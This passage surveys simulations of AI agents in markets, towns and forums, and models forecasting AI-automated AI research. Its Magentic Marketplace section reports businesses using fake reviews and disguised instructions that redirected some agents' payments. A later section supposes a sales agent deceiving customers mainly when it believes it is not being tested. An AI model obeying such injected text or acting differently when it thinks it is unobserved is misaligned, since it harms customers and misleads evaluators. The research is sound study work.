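Anand and colleagues gave 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model, representing AI investors rather than people, the same description of the game. The copies chose correctly when the fund was very weak or very strong, and the risk of default hardly affected them. In the middle range, however, some withdrew and some stayed. In their written reasoning, some expected the other copies to choose the outcome that was best for everyone, while others treated those copies' choices as a coin toss or prepared for the worst.

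Less precise information helped the copies of the language model to coordinate. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, they all reasoned that investors would withdraw below some threshold, and their behaviour closely matched the theory. Fewer copies withdrew when the description referred only to "Action A" and "Action B", without mentioning funds or investing. Anand and colleagues tested only one language model, so another might behave differently.

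The game helps to explain why AI investors might leave together, but it has no market price and nobody who buys when others sell, so it cannot show how far prices would fall if they did. Copies of R1 with the same instructions disagreed in the game, so identical models do not necessarily act alike.

### AI wealth advisers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) presents an ABM in which AI advisers manage many people's savings and the advisers' trades move prices. The advisers follow rules, and no language model runs in the simulation, but Kohli used measurements of real language models to set how similar the advisers' opinions are.

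Each adviser's view of a share combines four things: a consensus among all AI models, an interpretation specific to the company that provides the model, the client's personal circumstances, and recent returns. Leaving out recent returns, the average correlation between two clients' advisers is

correlation = (1 − personal share) × (consensus + (1 − consensus) × concentration)

Concentration is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal providers. In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, and concentration was 0.66. With a personal share of 0.4 and a consensus of 0.48, the correlation is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49. However many clients the advisers serve, their views are about as diverse as those of two independent investors (1 / 0.49).

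An adviser updates its choice of shares when the client talks to it. The client has a 10% chance of doing so on a day after no market movement and a 70% chance after a movement four times the usual size. Many advisers also apply automatic risk rules every day. Half reduce a client's shareholdings when markets become more volatile, and 30% sell half of them after the client has lost 15%. In the main version, they trade immediately.

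For the rest of the market, Kohli used 33 years of returns from 20 large American companies, cut into blocks of about 20 days and joined in random order. Kohli assumed values from 1% to 15% for the advisers' share of the market, because AI advisers do not yet trade enough to provide data.

Kohli measured joint selling by how far the advisers' own trades pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

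| Share of the market that AI advisers manage | Fall caused by their trades |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62% |
| 5% | 1.41% |
| 15% | 2.16% |

The damage grows more slowly than the advisers' market share because, in the model, the effect of a sale on the price grows roughly with the square root of its size. Even with a 15% market share, the advisers hardly changed ordinary volatility, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the danger. The AI advisers caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much joint selling as conventional automated advisers with the same views, which review each client once a month on different days.

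Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. They deepened the 39.7% crash of 2020 by another 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 low 1.5 percentage points shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

### Crowding is different from selling everything

In Kohli's simulations, the dominance of a few AI models did not make joint selling worse. When advisers acted strongly on their views and managed 5% of the market, the fall was 1.44% with a single provider and 2.05% when the advisers' views were all independent.

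An opinion about shares usually moves money from one share to another. If millions of advisers prefer the same company, they buy its shares and sell others, but they sell little of the market as a whole. To sell everything at once, they need a common reason to hold fewer shares of any kind, which the risk rules provide. When Kohli made advisers act more strongly on their views, extreme price movements in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, while joint selling stayed about the same.

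In this model, crowding can even reduce the price falls caused by joint selling. Suppose the advisers want to sell one unit each of shares A and B, and the price effect is the square root of the total imbalance. With no other trades, both prices fall by 1. Suppose instead that crowding has already created buying of 3 units in A and selling of 3 in B. The extra sales then lower A's price effect from +1.73 to +1.41 and B's from −1.73 to −2, an average fall of 0.29. This benefit depends on the square root. When Kohli made price effects proportional to the size of trades, concentration had no clear effect in either direction.

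Concentration did matter when only one provider made a mistake. Kohli made one provider's advisers too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When all providers made the same mistake, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of their market shares.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, find a greater danger in similarity. In their theoretical model, systemic risk is proportional to the correlation between AI signals if nothing else changes. Qiu and Han (2026) use a simulated market to argue that AI traders can cause instability if they represent the state of the market in similar ways.

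The disagreement depends partly on whether the models' views are similar about individual companies or about the whole market. A shared preference for one company's stock over another's causes crowding, whereas a shared prediction that the whole market will fall causes joint selling, as in Kohli's experiment with mistaken providers. In a simulation with only one asset, the two are the same, because traders who dislike that asset have nothing else to buy. Data on whether AI advisers' views are mostly similar about individual companies or about the whole market would help to settle which result is more relevant.

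Central banks and other authorities have also warned about herding. Kohli cites reports by the International Monetary Fund in 2024 and the Bank of England in 2025, among others, and argues that earlier work named the risk from AI advisers without quantifying it. Some central banks publish their own simulations, such as *The deeds of speed*, a Bank of England staff working paper that presents an ABM of flash crashes. Such papers are not official positions, and the ECB's paper on AI investors carries a disclaimer to that effect.

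### Circuit breakers and other remedies

Exchanges rely mainly on circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall. The E-mini's five-second pause is a small example. A market-wide breaker, whose lowest threshold is a 7% fall, halts trading in all American shares. It did so four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

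A circuit breaker's trigger has to suit the speed of the price fall it is meant to stop. Paulin and colleagues modelled five-second trading pauses that began when an asset's price fell 1.3% within one second, but crashes still spread from asset to asset. They counted a 5% fall over five minutes as a flash crash, but a steady fall of that size averages less than 0.02% a second and would never trigger a pause. They concluded that precautions before a crash may work better than intervention during it, because distress spread within minutes.

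Kohli compared several precautions, with AI advisers managing 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in joint selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% |
| Much more personal advice | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each adviser's views | +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| A limit on the advisers' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% |
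| The last three combined | −63% |

The successful remedies keep advisers from selling at the same time. The combination reduced joint selling by 59% to 70% across 14 other sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients. Random noise made advisers trade far more, which cost clients over 2% a year in the strongest version.

The best remedy depended on the risk rule. When every adviser reacted to volatility, varied settings reduced joint selling by 65%, and slower trading reduced it by 19%. When every adviser reacted to losses, slower trading reduced joint selling by 34%. Varied settings made no clear difference in that case, because clients had already divided their money differently between shares and cash and so reached the loss limit at different times.

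More personalised advice reduced crowding, and a larger number of providers limited the damage from one provider's mistake. A regulator therefore has to decide which danger a rule is meant to reduce.

### Testing a model on crashes it has not seen

Paddrik and colleagues knew how the 2010 crash had unfolded when they built their model, so its simulated crash is weak evidence that the model could predict another. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2022) simulated the E-mini market in much finer detail, down to the millisecond, but it adds little evidence because there was still only one crash of that size to compare the simulation with.

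A model can also reproduce a crash when one of its parameters is wrong. Paulin and colleagues point out that the regulators' findings suggest the 16 high-frequency traders held about 3,000 contracts between them, whereas the 2012 model allowed each trader to hold that many. They used a much lower limit and also got a crash, so reproducing the crash is not enough to determine which limit is right, a common problem when several models fit the same data.

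As with the confidence trap model, a harder test would keep the settings fixed and include cases without a disaster. Traders had used the same kind of selling algorithm before 6 May 2010 with no known harm, so a modeller could feed in the large orders from those earlier days and check whether the simulated market stays stable.

Paddrik and colleagues took a step towards such a test in 2014. They used the ABM to find warning signs in the order book, then checked them against real data from the 2010 crash and a small crash in oil futures in September 2012. The best signs appeared about a minute before each crash. Two crashes are too few to show how often the signs would fail to appear before a crash, and to be useful, the signs must also not appear when no crash is coming.

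False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Paddrik and colleagues cite a count of 18,520 small flash crashes in single securities between 2006 and 2012, or roughly ten per trading day. An alarm that watched 5,000 shares for the 390 minutes of a trading day, and was wrong about each share in one minute out of 1,000, would give about 1,950 false alarms a day. If an exchange paused trading each time, it would do more harm than most of those crashes.

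Kohli tested a warning index more systematically. The index combines the size of AI advisers' trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. In 80 simulated economies that Kohli had not used to fit the index, its value in the first half of each simulation explained 56% of the variation in joint selling in the second half. The concentration of AI providers explained none of it. But the same model generated all the economies, so the test shows only that the index works if the model is right.

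The advisers' behaviour could be tested without waiting for a crash. A platform could give half its clients varied risk settings and the other half identical ones, and Kohli's model could predict how much less often clients in the first group would sell on the same day as each other. A few volatile weeks would show whether the prediction was right. The effect on prices would be harder to check, because it depends on how many buyers remain when everyone else wants to sell, and ordinary weeks provide little evidence of that.

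## Towns and markets populated by language models

The copies of DeepSeek's R1 in the investment fund game made their own choices instead of following written rules. Researchers now build whole ABMs this way, with language models as the residents of a town, the users of a social network or the buyers and sellers in a market. *Generative Agents* (2023) set the pattern with Smallville, a town whose residents remembered past events, formed relationships and passed on news over two simulated days.

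### How a language model takes its turn

A rule-based agent may need only a line of code, such as "withdraw if the fund's strength is below 0.56". With a language model, a typical turn has five steps:

1. The program works out what the agent can observe, such as nearby shops and people, and puts it into words.
2. It retrieves relevant notes from the agent's memory, a stored text of earlier events.
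3. It combines these with a description of the agent's character and goals and a list of possible actions. The combined text is the prompt.
4. The model replies with an action, such as buying a meal, and the program checks whether the action is possible.
5. The program updates the simulated world and adds the result to the agent's memory.

An agent run by a language model can respond to a rumour or an odd offer for which nobody wrote a rule, so the modeller no longer has to foresee every situation. But each decision takes far more computing than following a written rule. The town study described below used 21.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for 2.44 million decisions, or about 8,800 tokens per decision.

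Running language models is expensive, which discourages modellers from repeating their simulations. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate people interacting. Most relied on a single run, and none tested thoroughly how far the results depended on the settings. Runs are also hard to reproduce. A modeller can repeat an ordinary ABM exactly by reusing its random numbers, but a company may change or withdraw the language model that a simulation depends on.

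### Simulating people and simulating AI agents

In many of these simulations, the language model stands in for a person, and the results are only as accurate as its imitation of people. In others, the model represents an AI agent that companies might deploy, so the simulation is close to a direct test, much like running Waymo's actual driving software in simulated traffic. The modeller doesn't have to guess how the agents behave, but still invents the customers, prices and instructions around them.

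*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) gives a reason to test agents together. In its thought experiment, 100 fishing boats receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Testing one boat at a time would show that 90 captains behave well but miss the incentive that could change their behaviour.

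### A town economy run by 100 agents

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, in Pokhara, Nepal. The simulated town has 762 businesses and 3,981 priced items. Each agent has cash and a bank account, can see 80 metres, and chooses from 19 actions, such as working a shift, buying food or inviting someone to talk. Some agents own businesses and can change their prices and wages. The program tracks every rupee, and money enters or leaves only through one account for tourists and one for the government.

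Regmi and colleagues studied the effect of demand by comparing two-week runs that had few tourists with two-week runs that had twelve times as many. They call this a demand shock, but the figures come from separate runs, not from one town before and after a surge.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
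| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Share of items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

Businesses took in over a million rupees more, but wages rose by only about 7,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Busy restaurants in a real tourist town would probably raise prices, hire more staff or pay them more. The simulated owners rarely tried to do any of these, and agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions.

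The result depends partly on the design, because every item starts with a price and nothing in the program links higher revenue to higher wages. Regmi and colleagues do not conclude that the agents are irrational. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but did not test this. If the reminder made wages follow revenue, the weak response would be mainly due to the prompt.

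In another set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each after the first day. Almost two weeks later, they still had 96.7% of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4% of the grant, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. However, food is the only purchase among the economic actions the paper names, so the agents may have had little to spend the money on.

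The length of the run also affected the conclusions. The correlation between the agents' starting and final wealth rankings was 0.96 over two weeks, 0.83 in four runs of 12 weeks, and 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks. A researcher who stopped after two weeks, as many do, would have concluded that the agents' wealth ranking barely changes.

The agents also did not learn from an obvious obstacle. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the researchers had limited how many conversations an agent could have at once. Agents received the same plain error message thousands of times but kept sending invitations.

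### AI agents that shop for people

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace tests AI agents in the role they might have in a real market. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. It has to find everything the customer wants at the lowest price, and its success is

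customer's gain = value of the purchase − price

The value is twice the usual price if the purchase meets every requirement, and zero otherwise.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. The agents did worse with a more realistic search tool. When the list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

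The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%).

This haste may explain why longer lists did harm. Suppose a meal that usually costs $10 is worth $20 to a customer, but only if the restaurant has parking. If three suitable restaurants charge $9, $10 and $11, an agent that takes the first offer gains $10 on average, and one that waits for the cheapest gains $11. If the agent accepts an offer from a restaurant without parking, the customer loses the full price. When half of the first offers lack parking, the average gain from taking the first offer drops to about zero. A longer list contains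 more unsuitable businesses, so the first offer is more likely to come from one of them.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, but with GPT-4o and two smaller models, the fake instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest business.

The preference for the first offer came from the language models themselves, and a modeller writing rules for shopping agents might not have thought to include it. But the businesses could not learn from past sales, so the experiment cannot show whether they would start to compete on speed instead of quality. The experiment also used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Researchers can test this because the software is open source.

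### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

When researchers use a language model to simulate a person, they need evidence that it behaves like one. In Larooij and Törnberg's review, 15 of the 35 studies relied solely on subjective checks, such as whether the researchers, paid raters or another language model found the behaviour believable. Other studies used data but compared the wrong thing. For example, to learn how a change to a social network would affect its users, researchers need to check who reacts to whom, but many checked whether the posts resembled human writing.

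*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) identifies the related mistake of treating a whole simulation as validated after showing that one agent is convincing. In *Generative Agents*, 100 people compared the residents' interview answers. Even perfect scores would not have shown that news spreads through Smallville as it does through a real town.

Larooij and Törnberg also argue that these simulations are harder to interpret than rule-based ones. Schelling's segregation model is unrealistic, but anyone can follow how its simple rules produce segregation. A detailed model can instead be credible because it matches data. ABMs built on language models are usually neither easy to follow nor matched to data, because nobody can trace why the language model chose an action and few researchers calibrate the simulation. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social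 simulation* (2025), the later version of their review, adds that language models are trained on the scientific literature. A simulated crowd may conform because the model has learned about conformity experiments, even if nothing in the simulated interactions would cause conformity.

Supporters reply that these problems can be solved. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) recommends the method for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false ones. The best evidence for this view comes from comparisons with real people. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large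 Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised those results. But the simulated participants answered separately, whereas the outcome of an ABM depends on how agents affect one another.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 specific Americans in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person gave a two-hour interview and completed surveys, and a language model then predicted their answers to other questions. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

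| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given only age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The usual method, giving the model a short demographic description, was hardly better than choosing the most common answer. Adding interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between that result and how consistently people repeated their own answers. But they did not improve predictions of what people did with real money in economic games, where the simulated people were too rational. This is a serious weakness for ABMs in which agents spend, lend or trade.

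A simulated group can also match a real one for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which people on a network chose in each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours. For each neighbour, a player earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 if only the neighbour did, and nothing if the neighbour did not.

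The researchers chose Llama 4 from nine language models because it came closest to the human results, so its match with them is weak evidence. Like people, its copies cooperated less over the first rounds and then levelled off. But the copies varied much less than people and responded differently to what their neighbours had done. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 29% and 7 points for the copies.

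If both groups followed a bell curve, about 36 of the 625 people would cooperate in fewer than a tenth of rounds, but only about 2 of the copies would. A few extreme individuals can start a bank run or spread a harmful practice, so a simulation without them may make a system look more stable than it is. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the copies with players who chose at random. This brought some results closer to the human ones, but the remaining copies still responded to their neighbours differently from people.

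### Prompts, model versions and agreeable agents

The layout of a prompt can change a simulation's result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of a similar game. They described the same player personality in plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the format shifted the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by one point with another model. A researcher who used one format and one model could mistake an effect of the layout for a finding about cooperation.

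Ye and colleagues recommend varying such choices systematically before drawing conclusions, with stricter checks for studies meant to guide policy. The number of runs grows quickly. For example, three prompt formats, four models and three kinds of memory make 36 combinations, and running each one 30 times would take 1,080 runs, about 12 times as many as in the whole town study.

When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b in the town, the median agent's wealth was 23% lower and the agents' economic actions failed more than twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, but six pairs of runs may have been too few to detect a moderate one.

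Companies train language models to be helpful, and the models can remain agreeable even when playing people who would not be. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* lists excessive agreeableness among the method's main problems, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that the models may reproduce a biased average and overlook marginalised groups. In a simulated benefits office, agreeable applicants might accept wrong decisions that real people would appeal against. The simulation would then underestimate how many cases return, which determines whether the office can cope.

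If the simulation is about AI agents themselves, their agreeableness is not an error, because the deployed agents would be agreeable too. The prompt still matters, so researchers should use the one the company plans to use.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a rule-based trader, a language model may detect that its environment is simulated, for example because a town is too simple or a scenario resembles a well-known experiment, and then behave differently. R1's choices in the investment fund game changed with the wording of the description, but this does not show that R1 recognised a test.

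Suppose an AI sales agent deceives customers in 5% of the negotiations it believes are real and 0.1% of those it believes are tests. If it suspects a test in 90% of simulated negotiations, it deceives customers in about 0.6% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real negotiations, it deceives customers in about 4.8% of them, eight times the simulated rate. Running the simulation more times would not correct this error. A simulation can also overestimate the danger, because an agent that thinks nothing is at stake may take risks that it would avoid in real use.

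More realistic inputs should help. Regmi and colleagues found that simplified tests can mislead even when the agent does not recognise them as tests. Their software scored 100% in an early check with only three tools, but the check missed errors that occurred in the full town. They recommend replaying complete requests recorded during actual runs. A company could do the same with real customers' requests, with private details removed. But an agent's actions change what happens next, so the simulation has to invent the rest of the conversation, and the agent may notice.

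### Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum designed mainly for AI agents. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and found many of the statistical patterns known from human communities, along with some distinctive ones.

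Simulations had shown part of this. One by De Marzo and colleagues, included in Larooij and Törnberg's review, examined whether language models form networks in which a few members have very many connections, as on human social media. But this pattern is so common in online networks that finding human-like statistics on Moltbook is a weak test of any simulation.

Moltbook also differs from human forums. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) finds less coherence and less reciprocity between members than on Reddit. The simulations Larooij and Törnberg reviewed were not designed to predict this, because they all used language models to represent people. If the simulated users had rarely answered one another, the researchers would probably have treated it as a flaw and changed the prompt, even though it might have been a good forecast of how AI agents behave with each other.

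It is also unclear how much of Moltbook's activity came from AI agents acting on their own. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges a debate about human presence on the site, and a news headline cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent there. Researchers would have to separate the agents' own posts from those that people wrote or directed before using Moltbook to check a simulation.

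## Models of the race to build advanced AI

Researchers could compare their simulated social networks with Moltbook, but they have no real case to compare with simulations of how AI might take over AI research, because no company has yet completed that process. Governments and companies have to decide what to do before it is complete, so modellers simulate it anyway. Most of their models are SD models in substance, whatever their makers call them. Some are used to forecast when AI will reach certain abilities, and others to study competition between countries or companies.

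### AI that speeds up AI research

The central stock is software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. Research is the flow that raises it. Better AI does more of the research, which is reinforcing feedback. But developers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work, which is balancing feedback. Many of the models use an equation from the economics of growth:

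growth rate of efficiency = research effort / efficiency^β

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency^m, because better AI contributes more. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies research effort by 2^m and the effort needed for the next doubling by 2^β, so

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(β − m)

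The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes if the first doubling takes a year.

| Time for each doubling | m − β | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% less than for the last | 0.51 | 3.2 years |
| The same | 0 | 10 years |
| 20% more than for the last | −0.26 | 26 years |

In the first row, even infinitely many doublings would take only 3.3 years, so the equation must stop being true at some point. Nobody can measure m or β precisely, and a shift of less than 0.8 in the difference between them is enough to change the result from three years to 26.

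### The AI Futures Model

The rates in the first and last rows come from two conflicting versions of a forecast by the AI Futures Project. The older version is the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development. In that model, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the newer version, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only judgement about research improves. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the older model.

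The newer model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding until it could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it makes all human researchers obsolete. In the third, it improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The main inputs are forecasts of a leading company's computing power and staff. In outline, the program repeats these calculations:

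1. Multiply the computing power used for training by software efficiency to get "effective compute", the model's measure of AI capability.
2. Use effective compute to set the share of coding tasks that AI can do and the quality of its research taste.
3. Combine coding work with the computing power available for experiments to get the rate of experiments. Plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other.
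4. Multiply that rate by research taste to get research effort, and update software efficiency with the growth equation.

The modellers then run the model many times with different parameter values. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of these values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

The date of the first milestone originally depended on measurements by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Modellers have to guess what horizon would be enough to replace a coding staff, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, wondered whether it was a month or 100 years. They also have to guess whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI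 R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter alone could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, adopted an alternative in August. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

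Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. A METR experiment that probably underestimated the present uplift put it at 1.2 at most, which would move the date to May 2029. A doubling time of 3.6 months, roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, would move it to November 2027. Both changes are much smaller than the gap between 2028 and 2049.

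A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. However, the three methods differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, so their agreement does not test the rest of the model. The forecasters also disagreed. Their median dates for the Automated Coder, which included their own adjustments, were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

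Changes to the model's structure have mattered more than new data. Using one forecaster's median values, the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while its replacement predicted one in December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference came from reducing the effect of partial automation, partly because the older model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

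### A model with eight parameters

METR's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out research taste and time horizons, and treats all research work alike:

growth rate of efficiency = (human labour / (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ / efficiency^β

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so automating half the tasks is equivalent to doubling the staff, and automating 99% is equivalent to multiplying it by 100. But α is small, because extra labour helps less when experiments need scarce computing power. If α is 0.25, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only 3.2-fold.

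Even so, the median run reaches 99% automation in 2032, because computing power keeps growing too. The date depends most on β and on how much more capable AI must become to automate a given share of the remaining work. The note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Other models give dates in this period. Epoch AI, a research group, built one called GATE in which investment buys computing power, more capable AI raises economic output, and that output funds more investment. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median values give 2034 for AI that can do almost everything. An older model by Tom Davidson originally gave 2040, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

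This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share a growth equation and many of their numbers. METR's note describes its parameters as educated guesses, drawn from other timelines models and from asking around. It also says the model probably can't be tested on data from before 2026, because AI did little AI research before 2025. A model without the feedback loop would fit those years about equally well.

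### The November 2026 update

The first substantial data on the loop came from METR's 11-week examination of whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

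Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every run that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for AI that makes human researchers obsolete was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

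Discarding runs is a legitimate way to calibrate a model, but it assumes that at least some of the runs have the right structure. A surprising measurement is also evidence against the model itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is right and a 10% chance that some other explanation is. The measurement had a 4% chance under the model and a 40% chance under the other explanation. After the measurement, the other explanation is slightly more likely than the model (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 against 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036). The filtered runs cannot include the other explanation, because they all come from the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusions.

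### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes from both software and training compute, so doubling it through software alone requires software to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

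Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures implausible. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, making each researcher 7 times as fast is worth having 49 times the staff. If AI provided that speed-up, Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. In OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, the median respondent would give up only 40% of their colleagues to use frontier AI instead of an older model. By the same rule, this implies that researchers work 1.3 times as fast, which Tadepalli estimates would raise overall progress by 10% to 12%.

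Tadepalli also suspects that faster growth in the computing power used for experiments is another cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experiments to run. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast even without any help from AI.

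How much this objection matters depends on which of METR's figures is right. Dividing by 1.24 reduces a doubling to about 1.6, which is still a large effect, but reduces the estimate of 1.4 to about 1.13, close to the figure Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's survey. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by publishing how fast its experimental compute has grown.

Tadepalli's other main objection is that an AI could excel at AI research and still fall short of superintelligence, because it might lack data on medicine, law or business that could take years to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on the step from excelling at AI research to superintelligence, so the forecast dates for that step still depend on the model's assumptions.

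Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities involved in the earlier steps are also getting harder to measure. Different measures can also give conflicting results. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. Yet by their reading of METR's report, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

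### RAND's two competing economies

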